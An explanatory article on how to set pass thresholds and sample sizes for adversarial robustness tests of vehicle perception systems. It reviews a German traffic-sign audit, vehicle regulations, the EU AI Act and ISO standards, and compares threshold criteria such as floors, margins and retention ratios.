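# How to set pass thresholds and sample sizes for adversarial robustness tests of safety-critical perception systems

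## What does an adversarial robustness test of a perception system have to decide?

An adversarial robustness test measures how well a system performs its task while someone tries to make it fail. A perception system is the part of a car, aircraft or other machine that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "stop sign ahead" or "runway edge on the left". The rest of the machine acts on these statements, so a wrong one can cause a missed stop or late braking. The test ends in a pass or a fail. Before it starts, someone has to decide which attacks to run, how many encounters to run them in, and what result is good enough to pass.

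Sign recognition in a car typically takes two steps. A detector finds the regions of a camera image that contain a sign, a vehicle or a person, and a classifier then identifies the sign. Both are usually neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from thousands of labelled example images rather than from rules written by an engineer. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a program how it will respond to an image unlike its examples, so the tester has to run it on such images.

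### Attacks, weather and noise

Rain, glare and a dirty lens spoil camera images by chance, but an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage to a particular system. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 study for two European Union bodies, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues accordingly separate unintentional threats, which arise from the technology's shortcomings, from intentional ones. They also distinguish poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, from evasion, where the attacker manipulates the input to a finished system. Robustness tests of finished systems deal with evasion.

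Deliberate disturbances can cause much larger errors than random ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) disturbed the part of the camera image showing the car in front and measured how far this shifted the distance estimate of OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. When the other car was within 20 metres, random noise shifted the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, while an optimised attack shifted it by 34.45 metres.

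The second experiment, on a stop sign detector, gave the opposite result. The detector still found 89% of the signs under the same type of optimised attack, but only 63% under random noise. A competent search with the same freedom to change pixels should do at least as much harm as random noise, so the attack was probably poorly suited to the task or the noise was stronger. A good score under attack can always reflect a poor attack rather than a robust detector, which is a recurring problem for anyone setting a threshold.

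Good performance in ordinary conditions can't replace the test either. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared two traffic sign classifiers, one with 99.0% accuracy and one with 97.4%. Under random noise, rotation and changes in brightness, both still recognised at least 93.9% of the images they had originally recognised. When every pixel could change independently within a fixed limit, the less accurate classifier still recognised about half of those images, and the more accurate one recognised virtually none.

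### Digital and physical attacks

A digital attack changes the pixel values of an image after the camera has recorded it. A real attacker would need access to the data inside the vehicle, but a tester needs only a computer and can repeat the attack on thousands of images.

A physical attack changes the scene in front of the camera with a sticker, a printed patch or a projected image. Dede and colleagues describe several on real cars. Researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla read the limit as 85 mph. Others projected a sign from a drone, and Mobileye, a widely used driver-assistance product, treated the sign as real. Physical attacks are harder to carry out because a pattern that works on a still image tends to lose its effect as distance, angle and light change. Attackers compensate by randomly varying these conditions while they search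 for a pattern, so that the final one works across many views.

### The terms of a test

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The attacker may want the system to misread a stop sign in any way, or specifically to read it as a speed limit sign.

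The *attack budget* limits the size of a patch, the change per pixel, the number of queries and the computing time. Without a budget, every system would fail, because the attacker could cover a sign completely.

*Nominal performance* is how well the system does its task in stated conditions when nobody attacks it. *Attacked performance* is how well it does the same task in the same conditions under a stated attack. The words "under a stated attack" matter, and a little notation shows why. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attacker's power as a set S of allowed changes. A system truly withstands attack on an image x if it gives the right answer for x + δ for every change δ in S. No tester can try every δ. An attack algorithm searches S for a harmful one, and when it comes back empty-handed there may still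 be one that it missed. Hence

true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack that the tester ran.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that one can never be certain that a given attack finds the most harmful example. A system's failure under attack is therefore solid evidence that it is not robust within the given budget, but the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how well the attack searched.

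A *scenario* is one specified encounter, such as approaching one stop sign at 50 km/h at dusk. It may yield dozens of camera frames, all with the same sign, the same light and, under a physical attack, the same sticker. A *test run* is one execution of a scenario, with or without an attack. The *pass threshold* is the value the measured result must reach.

The verdict can be wrong in two ways. *False acceptance* means passing a system that does not meet the requirement, which puts a vulnerable system on the road. *False rejection* means failing a system that does meet it, which wastes the manufacturer's money and may keep a useful safety function from drivers. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Either error can also result from chance in the sampling or from a badly chosen test. If the attack is too weak, vulnerable systems can pass, and if the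 attack budget is larger than any real attacker could have, sound systems can fail.

### An early audit of a traffic sign classifier

Few published audits go all the way from a written requirement to a verdict under attack. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues) describes one that does, conducted in 2023 by the German car-parts supplier ZF, the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik and Germany's federal office for information security (BSI). It was a feasibility exercise, and BSI has since moved on to newer work, most recently its *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025). But the audit is small enough to examine in full, and it raises nearly every difficulty of the subject.

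The team first searched existing vehicle standards for provisions relevant to AI and wrote 50 generic requirements. Requirement 7 reads: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." They rated it "highly recommended" at all four risk levels of ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. From ten candidate functions, they chose to audit a traffic sign assistant, which shows the driver the current signs and does not control the car. They acknowledged that lane keeping and the detection of road users matter more for safety, but chose sign recognition because it was simpler and cheaper to test.

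For each requirement, the team chose and justified the parameters, then described the test and gave a verdict. Requirement 7 has two parameters, "performance" and "allowed worst-case error". The team measured performance as accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. For the allowed error, they required an accuracy above 90%, with heavy rain as the bad case.

The system under test was a ResNet-18, a standard, moderate-sized image classifier. The team trained it on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of sign, without the usual artificial variation of the training images. When they added simulated rain to 2,580 images, the classifier got 2,031 right, or about 79%. When they repeated the test with an adversarial attack (PGD with a budget of 0.3) instead of rain, it got 552 right, or about 21%. It failed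 both tests (von Twickel, 2023, slides in *Towards Secure AI Systems*).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the network's internals to calculate whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that increases it. It repeats this many times, and after each step it brings any pixel that is too far from its original value back within the permitted budget. Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard robustness test by arguing that attacks using the same kind of information would do little better.

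A budget of 0.3 is large. It usually means that the attack may change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Mądry and colleagues did use 0.3, but on handwritten digits, where almost every pixel is either black or white and a shift of that size leaves the digit legible. For small colour photographs they allowed 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 0.03, and even then the network they had trained specifically to resist PGD reached only 46% accuracy under attack. Photographs of traffic signs are much closer to those photographs than to the digits. Where the light and dark parts of a sign differ by less than 0.6, as they easily can at dusk, the attack can darken one and lighten the other until both are the same grey, and no classifier or human could read the result. Accuracy above 90% at this budget may be impossible for any system, in which case we learn little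 about this one from its verdict under PGD.

### What the audit left open

The 90% threshold has hardly any support. Alagarswamy and colleagues justify it in one sentence, on the grounds that heavy rain is common in Germany and the assistant is still reliable enough at 90% accuracy. They add that the figure is only an example, that it might have to change with the operating conditions or the level of automation, and that a real case needs a rationale from domain experts. This leaves the hardest part of the job, justifying the threshold, to somebody else. A display that misreads one sign in ten is a nuisance to a driver who can see the road, but the same error rate is more serious in a car that sets its own speed. The procedure includes no method for adjusting the threshold to reflect that difference.

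The team also did not relate the 90% threshold to the classifier's accuracy without disturbances. Their paper omits this nominal accuracy, but von Twickel's slides give it as above 99%, so rain lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the attack by about 78. Readers of the paper alone cannot tell whether the 79% accuracy in rain was due to the rain or to a mediocre classifier. A fixed 90% threshold would also pass a system that drops from 91% to 90% but fail one that drops from 99% to 89%.

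It is also unclear which attacker the test represents. PGD as the team used it needs the full network and write access to the image data, and an attacker with both could probably do more serious harm than altering the car's sign display. The team point out that physical attacks pose the larger threat and are more important to test against. They name the attack and its budget but not the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts, all of which affect how thoroughly PGD searches. For a network with no defences at so large a budget, 21% is if anything a high score, and a more thorough attack might well have lowered it. That would not have changed the verdict here, but it could have for a system that scored 92%.

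The audit applied the same 90% threshold to rain and to attacks, although the two results mean different things. The rain figure is an average over images with one kind of simulated rain, so it estimates how often the classifier errs in such weather, if the simulation is accurate. The attack figure is the share of images for which a deliberate search found no way to cause an error. It does not estimate how often anything happens on the road, because nobody knows how often such an attacker will turn up. One could defend a lower threshold for attacks by arguing that they are rare, or a higher one by arguing that an attacker will choose the worst possible place. The audit contains no argument for either.

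The public GTSRB test set holds 12,630 images, and Alagarswamy and colleagues also do not explain why they used 2,580 or how they picked them. This hardly matters for their results, because chance cannot explain an 11-point shortfall in a sample of that size, but if they had measured 91%, sampling error alone could have decided the verdict. More seriously, the images are cropped pictures of single signs that have already been located, so the study did not test the detector. The images are also not scenarios, in which a car sees the same sign many times as it approaches. An accuracy of 90% per image might mean that every approach has a few misread frames, which the software can correct by combining them with the others, or that one sign in ten is misread throughout the approach. A sticker makes the second pattern more likely, because it is present in every frame.

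Averaging over all signs can also hide complete failure on some of them. The sample of 2,580 images may well have held 60 of each of the 43 kinds of sign, since 43 times 60 is 2,580 and the team used 60 images of each kind in another part of the audit. If so, a classifier could have got every image of four kinds wrong, including "stop" and "give way", and still have passed with 2,340 correct answers, or 90.7%.

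## What do laws and standards require, and which numbers do they leave out?

The German audit team had to choose its own 90% threshold partly because no rule set one. Alagarswamy and colleagues noted that neither UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, nor ISO 26262 addressed AI. BSI (2023) likewise said the important automotive regulations largely lacked AI-specific features. Lawmakers and standards bodies have published much more since then, some of it covering deliberate attacks. But it is still mostly up to the manufacturer to choose the minimum score under attack and the number of scenarios, with an authority checking the reasons.

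In the EU, Japan and many other countries, the law requires manufacturers to get *type approval* from a public authority before selling a new vehicle model. The authority may leave the testing to a specialist company, called a technical service. Many of the requirements come from UN regulations, which a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) drafts. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary, though authorities and customers often accept compliance as evidence of good practice.

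### Cybersecurity approval

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is its internal processes for finding and handling cyber risks, and then an approval for each vehicle type. It must assess the risks to the vehicle, protect against them, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" testing of the protection. The approval authority or its technical service then tests a vehicle by sampling, focusing on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. The regulation does not quantify "sufficient" or specify a sample size.

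Each authority has its own criteria. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, summarises guidance on how authorities share them through a common database. An authority uploads its information at least 14 days before it grants its first approval, and again whenever it changes its methods or criteria. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment. This may eventually lead to a common practice, but the exchange is among authorities, and testers have no obvious way to find out which scores have passed.

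It is also unclear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a stop sign. It defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the sticker doesn't touch any of those components. A manufacturer that reads this definition narrowly can leave stickers out of its risk assessment, and then it has no protection against them to test.

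### Approval of automated driving

Self-driving vehicles need a further approval. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the terms for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs, or in a car park. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that it does not increase overall risk compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative fatality rate.

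The performance requirements address attacks against the driving system in a single sentence, which requires protection from unauthorised access in accordance with Regulation No. 155, and a sticker on a sign involves no such access. The safety analysis that the manufacturer must prepare is broader and has to cover cybersecurity threats, intentional tampering with the driving system, and situations in which the system misunderstands its surroundings. The sticker fits none of these categories neatly, because it does not touch the electronics, and the attacker tampers with the sign rather than the car and causes the misunderstanding deliberately. A careful assessor would insist on analysing the sticker somewhere, but the choice of category affects how the manufacturer handles it. The manufacturer would go back to the methods of Regulation No. 155 for a cybersecurity threat, but would treat a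 misunderstood scene much like rain or glare.

The Commission set numeric requirements for ordinary traffic. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian from view, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A formula gives the shortest warning at which the vehicle must still avoid a road user who cuts in. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, this is 1.64 seconds if all occupants are seated and belted. These figures follow from reaction times and braking power, but no similar calculation gives a tolerable share of misread signs under attack.

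The manufacturer must document the results of the overall validation and their uncertainty, but the documentation template sets no limit on that uncertainty. Assessors may set minimum thresholds for test coverage, but the regulation does not specify any values. The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and the validation plans are robust enough, and it tests as many functions on a track as it considers necessary. *Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues), the final report of a French project on automated transport, adds that none of the performance requirements refers to a possible AI component.

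The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026. It opens the way for manufacturers to sell unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, where the earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. It also adds technical requirements for this use, under which the approval authority now sets the pass and fail criteria instead of the manufacturer. The manufacturer still specifies the top speed, up to 30 km/h, and the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Testers place this object in up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the authority may add conditions.

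A UN regulation on automated driving systems will reach much further. The UNECE forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel global technical regulation serves countries such as the United States that do not use the UN type-approval system. The UN regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

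The draft global text requires an automated vehicle to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The manufacturer shows this in a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the draft and adds that authorities may require demonstrations, audits or further tests. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that both regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

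Numbers could still come from guidance or national regulations. The UNECE working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, is reviewing a guidance and interpretation document, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that delegates expect a vote on it in March. China's representative told GRVA that China's own regulation would build on the global draft with additional and more detailed provisions.

### The AI Act and its detour through vehicle law

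The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about attacks than any of these vehicle rules. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data and against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the system err. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require it to declare accuracy under attack. The article also does not define an appropriate level, and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

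Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act lists motor vehicles among the products to which only a few of its provisions apply, because these products already have their own approval systems. For vehicles, it amends the type-approval laws so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, "into account" when it adopts further rules on AI safety components. Car manufacturers will therefore have a duty to make their systems resist adversarial examples only once the Commission writes one into vehicle law, in whatever form it chooses. The same arrangement applies to civil aviation, where it would cover the recognition of runway markings. Article 15 does apply directly to systems that identify people by their faces at a distance.

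Regulation 2022/1426 is an obvious place for such a rule, since the Commission adopted it under one of the provisions that the AI Act amends. The Commission could have started with the March 2026 amendment. In the recitals, it cites progress in valet parking and the need to align definitions with UNECE as reasons for the changes, and does not mention the AI Act.

### What the standards add

Two standards divide the problem of the sticker inconveniently. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian against low sun. The developer sets acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and derives validation targets from them, such as a number of hours to drive without a certain kind of failure. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. Under that standard,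 the developer rates how feasible each attack is and how much harm it could do, then decides how to treat the risk. *Automotive Cyber Security*, a position paper from the German car industry association VDA, presents ISO/SAE 21434 as a support for the management system that Regulation No. 155 requires.

A stop sign covered in ordinary graffiti falls under ISO 21448, while one with a sticker optimised to fool the network falls under ISO/SAE 21434, even if both make the network fail in the same way. ISO 21448 leads to a statistical target, though not one designed for attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 leads to a risk rating, which a developer can complete without stating what share of signs the system must read correctly under attack. ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification on AI and safety, was published in December 2024. Under it, the developer derives safety requirements for each AI component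 and considers robustness among other properties, but also chooses the numerical values.

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft dated 8 December 2025 on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, comes closer than any other standard to giving a procedure for setting thresholds. ISO circulates a Draft International Standard (DIS) for comment and can still change it. ISO/IEC (2025) requires the developer to specify, at the start of a project, which disturbances the system must withstand, how strong they are and why. Thresholds "shall be defined", and the developer must justify them in the documentation. A developer who sets no threshold at this stage must set one during design and development, after considering a baseline evaluation of performance. New risks that emerge during development require new thresholds.

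Under the draft's main methods, which include measuring how far performance drops, the developer must set the threshold before the assessment, considering the task, the conditions of use, existing knowledge and good practice. This at least prevents anyone from seeing the score first and setting the threshold just below it. The fallback, in which the developer measures a baseline and then chooses a threshold, is weaker because the developer already knows roughly what the system can do and will be tempted to require no more than that. The draft gives no threshold figure or sample size.

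The draft would still have improved the German audit. It requires the developer to evaluate each part of the system's domain against a separate threshold and justify how it divides the domain. If the auditors had treated each kind of sign as a part, a classifier that missed every "stop" sign could not have passed by scoring well on average. The draft also requires separate tests of each disturbance where possible, plus tests of meaningful combinations, such as an attack in poor light.

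The duties continue after the test. Engineers often simplify a network's arithmetic so that it runs on the car's own chip. This can change how the network responds to an attack, so ISO recommends checking that the simplified version still meets the thresholds. Once the system is in use, ISO requires the developer to regularly collect representative data and check them against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning, each new version needs to be assessed on both old and new data. A re-evaluation repeats the initial verification and documents how the network and its domain have changed. When the system is retired, ISO recommends that the developer run a final assessment to help design its successor.

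These duties work better for weather than for attacks. Everyday driving data contain a fair amount of rain but almost no optimised stickers, so routine monitoring can confirm the rain threshold but reveals very little about performance under attack. Only new attack tests can measure that, and the draft does not require the developer to update the attacks as new ones appear, so a network could pass its re-evaluation five years later against outdated attacks.

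The passage on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. The tester computes the share of inputs misclassified under a fixed maximum disturbance, and can create the disturbance with the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) or other techniques. FGSM typically finds fewer errors because it takes one step while PGD takes many, but a developer could choose FGSM and still follow the text.

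### Guidance from Germany and France

BSI has tried to fill part of this gap with a technical guideline, which is not law. GRVA received the guideline and an accompanying document on 20 January 2025. The guideline's title indicates that it covers the process of deriving AI security requirements for a given car system and evaluating them in practice. UNECE's *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists it under AI in vehicles, an agenda item whose stated purpose was to exchange views, so nobody had to adopt anything. In June 2025 delegates were still discussing whether the UNECE forum should have a subgroup on AI.

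PRISSMA, a three-year French-funded project that ended in April 2024, brought together national testing and research institutes to work out how to test and audit automated transport that uses AI. Régnier and colleagues propose that every approval process first define its scope: the vehicle's task, the AI subsystems under test, and the division of work between audits, simulation, closed tracks and open roads. Anyone who leaves out a requirement would have to explain why. The proposed evaluation protocol then treats the choice of scenarios, the minimum coverage, and the choice of metrics and criteria as separate decisions. For coverage, it considers techniques such as border analysis, which looks for the conditions where a system begins to fail. Separating these decisions is more useful than imposing a single duty to test sufficiently, because the tester has to give a reason for each one.

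The table sets out who decides what under the laws and standards.

| Instrument | Duty that bears on attacks | Who must show it | Pass threshold | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Assess cyber risks, protect against them, test the protection | Manufacturer | No figure; each authority has its own criteria | No figure; authority tests by sampling |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended in 2026 | Cover cyber threats and tampering in the safety analysis | Manufacturer | Manufacturer defines acceptance criteria; authority sets them for valet parking | Authority decides how many functions to check on a track |
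| UN regulation on automated driving (not yet in force) | Show absence of unreasonable risk | Manufacturer | Safety case counts for more than strict criteria | Safety case counts for more than strict test methods |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resist adversarial examples, where appropriate | Provider; for cars, only through vehicle law | "Appropriate level" | None |
| ISO 21448 | None; excludes cybersecurity threats | Developer | Developer sets it | Developer derives it |
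| ISO/SAE 21434 | Rate and treat the risk of each attack | Developer | None | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Derive safety requirements for AI components | Developer | Developer derives it | None |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (draft) | Test against stated disturbances, including attacks | Developer | Developer must define and justify it; no figure | None |

### Why rule-makers leave the numbers open

A single number could hardly fit all the uses these texts cover. Regulation 2022/1426 covers both a car moving slowly through a parking garage and a lorry driving on a motorway between two depots, and Article 15 also applies to software that screens job applicants. A rate of misread signs that does little harm in the garage could kill people on the motorway.

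Attacks also change faster than regulations. Canada's delegate recalled that the UNECE work on automated driving had begun a decade before GRVA finished its drafts. A score under attack means little unless the rule names the attack, but a rule that did so would soon be out of date. Developers could also train their networks against that attack and neglect the rest. Delegates made a similar point about UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), a general text that recommends validating AI systems before deployment. It was planned as a resolution but was renamed a guidance document to reflect its level of maturity. Canada and the European Commission thought that even an endorsement was unnecessary for a "living document", and the carmakers' association OICA expected to update it as the technology progressed.

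Regulators also lack the data to calculate a tolerable failure rate. The Commission could derive its indicative fatality rate from accident statistics for buses, lorries and cars, but nobody keeps comparable statistics on attacks against perception systems, so a regulator would have to guess how often attacks occur. An official pass mark might also weaken the manufacturer's responsibility. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life, even after approval. If the law set the pass mark, a manufacturer whose car crashed could argue that its system had passed.

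These are good reasons not to put a single figure in a law, but much weaker reasons to leave the choice to the company that wants to pass. The classifier in the German audit scored 21% under PGD with a budget of 0.3. A manufacturer with the same result could cut the budget to 0.03, replace PGD with FGSM or lower the threshold to 20%, and give a respectable justification for any of these changes. The smaller budget is closer to what researchers use for colour photographs, FGSM appears in the draft standard, and a lower threshold could be defended on the grounds that the system only displays signs to a driver who can see the road.

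A system that falls short of the threshold can also pass by luck if the test is small. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a system's true success rate under attack is 85%. If the manufacturer runs 20 independent scenarios and needs 18 successes, the system passes about 40% of the time. With 500 scenarios and the same threshold, the chance is well below 1%. A rule that sets the percentage but not the number of scenarios therefore does little to limit the chance that an inadequate system passes.

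Convenience can unintentionally narrow a test. In one PRISSMA trial, the team excluded roundabouts, merge ramps and U-turns from the operational design domain (the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work) because the test track had none. That is reasonable for a trial that stays on the track, but if a commercial vehicle's domain were set the same way, what the system has to withstand would depend on the available test facilities.

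The approval authority is supposed to catch all this, and it can reject acceptance criteria, question the validation plan and order further tests. But it may not have the skill. To notice that an attack was too weak, an assessor has to know what a strong one would have achieved on that network. Spot checks of whether an argument is understandable and logical will not reveal this. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the new UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

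Rule-makers could deal with most of the conflict of interest without writing a figure into law. They could require the manufacturer to submit its threshold, attack budget and number of scenarios before the test, and require the authority to accept or change them before anyone has seen a result. The valet parking rules already give the authority control of the pass criteria, and the draft ISO standard requires the developer to fix the threshold in advance. Neither does the same for the attack budget or the number of scenarios, which can change the verdict just as easily.

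## How can the pass threshold be tied to performance without an attack?

As the German audit showed, a score under attack is hard to interpret unless the tester also knows how the system performs without an attack. A tester who measures both can set a pass threshold that uses both.

Let p₀ be nominal performance and p₁ attacked performance, each expressed as the share of scenarios in which the system does what the test requires. There are four simple ways to set the threshold:

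- A *floor* F is an absolute minimum for attacked performance: p₁ ≥ F. The 90% threshold of the 2023 German audit was a floor.
- A *margin* M is the largest performance drop that the tester accepts: p₀ − p₁ ≤ M.
- A minimum *retention ratio* R is the share of its nominal performance that the system must keep: p₁ / p₀ ≥ R.
- A maximum *error ratio* K limits how many times more often the system may fail under attack than without one: (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) ≤ K.

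The table applies them to two invented systems, with limits chosen only for illustration. For now, we assume that we know the true performance of both.

| Criterion | Limit | System A (98% → 93%) | System B (80% → 78%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | at least 90% | 93%: pass | 78%: fail |
| Margin | at most 5 points | 5 points: just passes | 2 points: pass |
| Retention ratio | at least 0.95 | 0.949: just fails | 0.975: pass |
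| Error ratio | at most 2 | 3.5: fail | 1.1: pass |

B passes all three relative tests, while A passes only one. Yet A is the better system, because it misreads 7 signs in 100 under attack, while B misreads 20 in 100 without an attack. The relative tests measure how much the attack changes performance, and B already fails so often that the attack adds few failures.

The relative tests also disagree about A. Rearranging the formulas gives the largest drop that each one allows:

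- margin: M
- retention ratio: (1 − R) × p₀
- error ratio: (K − 1) × (1 − p₀)

With the limits in the table, a system with a nominal performance of 98% may lose 5 points under the margin, 4.9 under the retention ratio and 2 under the error ratio. At 80%, it may lose 5, 4 and 20 points. The retention ratio is therefore slightly stricter than the margin for weak systems, while the error ratio allows a system that misreads one sign in five to get worse until it misreads two in five.

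Researchers often prefer the retention ratio for comparing models. *Too Big to Fool* (2024), a paper on language models, gives the usual argument that falls from 80% to 75% and from 60% to 55% are both 5 points, but the first model has lost 6.25% of its performance and the second 8.33%. *Robust Onion* (2026) uses the same ratio for object detectors on degraded images because it is independent of absolute performance and so allows comparisons between models and datasets. That independence makes the ratio useful in research but unsuitable as the only pass criterion, because the safety of people in front of the car depends on absolute performance.

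The ratio can also overstate a system's robustness when guessing scores above zero. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (2024) divides the drop in AUROC by nominal AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that fell from 0.95 to pure guessing would still have a retention ratio of 0.53. The paper sensibly reports the absolute values too.

The error ratio is more useful than its treatment of B suggests. When accuracy falls from 98% to 93%, a drop of only five percentage points, the system misreads three and a half times as many signs. In *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*, Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020) describe ISAR-SAFE, a drug trial in which far fewer patients than expected came to harm. The new treatment comfortably met its margin in percentage points, but the data were consistent with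 a threefold increase in risk, so the investigators did not claim success.

The error ratio depends on the few failures that occur without an attack. If a system fails 1 scenario in 400 without an attack and 4 in 400 with one, the ratio is 4, but if it fails none without an attack, the ratio is undefined. Testing against a limit on the ratio can also take more data than testing against a limit on the difference. For a trial with an expected risk of 5% and a tolerable risk of 10%, Quartagno and colleagues calculate that each group needs 400 patients if the limit is a difference and 832 if it is a ratio. A tester should probably report the error ratio but not base the verdict on it.

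### Combining a floor with a margin

System B shows why a margin needs a floor. It is less clear why a test with a floor also needs a margin, because if 90% accuracy under attack is safe enough, the system's accuracy without an attack may seem irrelevant. For example, a system that falls from 99.9% to 90% passes a 90% floor, although under attack it misreads one sign in ten instead of one in a thousand.

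One reason to limit the drop from performance without an attack is that the score measured under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case performance. A drop of ten points is evidence of a weakness that a better attack might exploit further, while a drop from 91% to 90% shows no such weakness, at least with this attack.

A margin is also less sensitive than a fixed floor to how difficult the sampled scenarios are. Suppose a system scores 99% in daylight and 94% at dusk, and the same sticker lowers both scores by 5 points. With a 90% floor, the system passes if the tester samples mostly daylight and fails if the tester samples mostly dusk. The drop is 5 points in either case.

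Under this combination, an excellent system can fail while a worse one passes. Suppose system C falls from 99.9% to 94% under attack. Its drop of 5.9 points fails a 5-point margin that system A passes, although C performs better than A both with and without the attack. The manufacturer could make C pass by lowering its nominal performance to 98.9%, with performance under attack still at 94%. Switching to another relative criterion does not help, because C has a retention ratio of 0.941 and an error ratio of 60.

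One fix is to cap the nominal score at, say, 98% before calculating the drop. C would then have a drop of 4 points and pass. But for every system above the cap, this amounts to a second floor at 93%, and a large drop no longer serves as a warning. It seems better to treat a large drop as a reason for further testing. The test plan could require a system that clears the floor, but whose drop exceeds the margin, to face a stronger attack and pass if it still clears the floor. Manufacturers would then have no reason to make a good system worse.

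Defences raise the opposite problem, because many of them improve performance under attack but reduce nominal performance, and the developer can often choose the balance. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained two standard image classifiers at several settings of a trade-off parameter and found that raising it lowered accuracy on ordinary images and increased accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with undefended ones and finds that the robust models do worse on ordinary images on average, whichever reference it uses. The smallest gap in any category was 7.71 points.

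Suppose an attack cuts an undefended system's accuracy from 98% to 85%, so it fails both conditions. After the developer hardens the system, the attack cuts its accuracy from 92% to 90.5%. It now meets both the floor and the margin, and its accuracy under attack is 5.5 points higher. But in ordinary traffic it misreads 8 signs in 100 instead of 2. If all misreadings do equal harm, the hardened system does less harm overall only if attackers interfere with more than 52% of signs. Misreadings under attack may well be worse, since an attacker can choose the place, but if attackers interfere with one sign in a thousand, those misreadings would have to be about 1,100 times as harmful as ordinary ones for the hardened system to do less harm.

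A defence can therefore meet both the floor and the margin while making the car more dangerous. To prevent this, the test needs a third condition, on nominal performance. This can be a fixed minimum or a limit on how far the hardened system may fall behind an undefended one. *VanillaBench* uses the second approach, subtracting the accuracy of a reference model from that of the robust model, and warns that a weak reference makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. For a vehicle, the natural reference is the best undefended version that the manufacturer could have sold. *VanillaBench* also does not combine the loss of accuracy and the gain in robustness into one number. A test should do the same, because a weighted average would let a high score under attack make up for poor performance in ordinary traffic.

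### Testing the same scenarios twice

The performance drop is meaningful only if both measurements come from the same scenarios. If the tester measures nominal performance on open roads in June and attacked performance on a test track in November, the difference between the scores also reflects changes in the light, the road and the choice of signs. Those changes could make a harmless attack look serious or hide a serious one. The tester should therefore run each scenario twice, once with the attack and once without, and keep everything else the same, including the sign, speed, distance and light.

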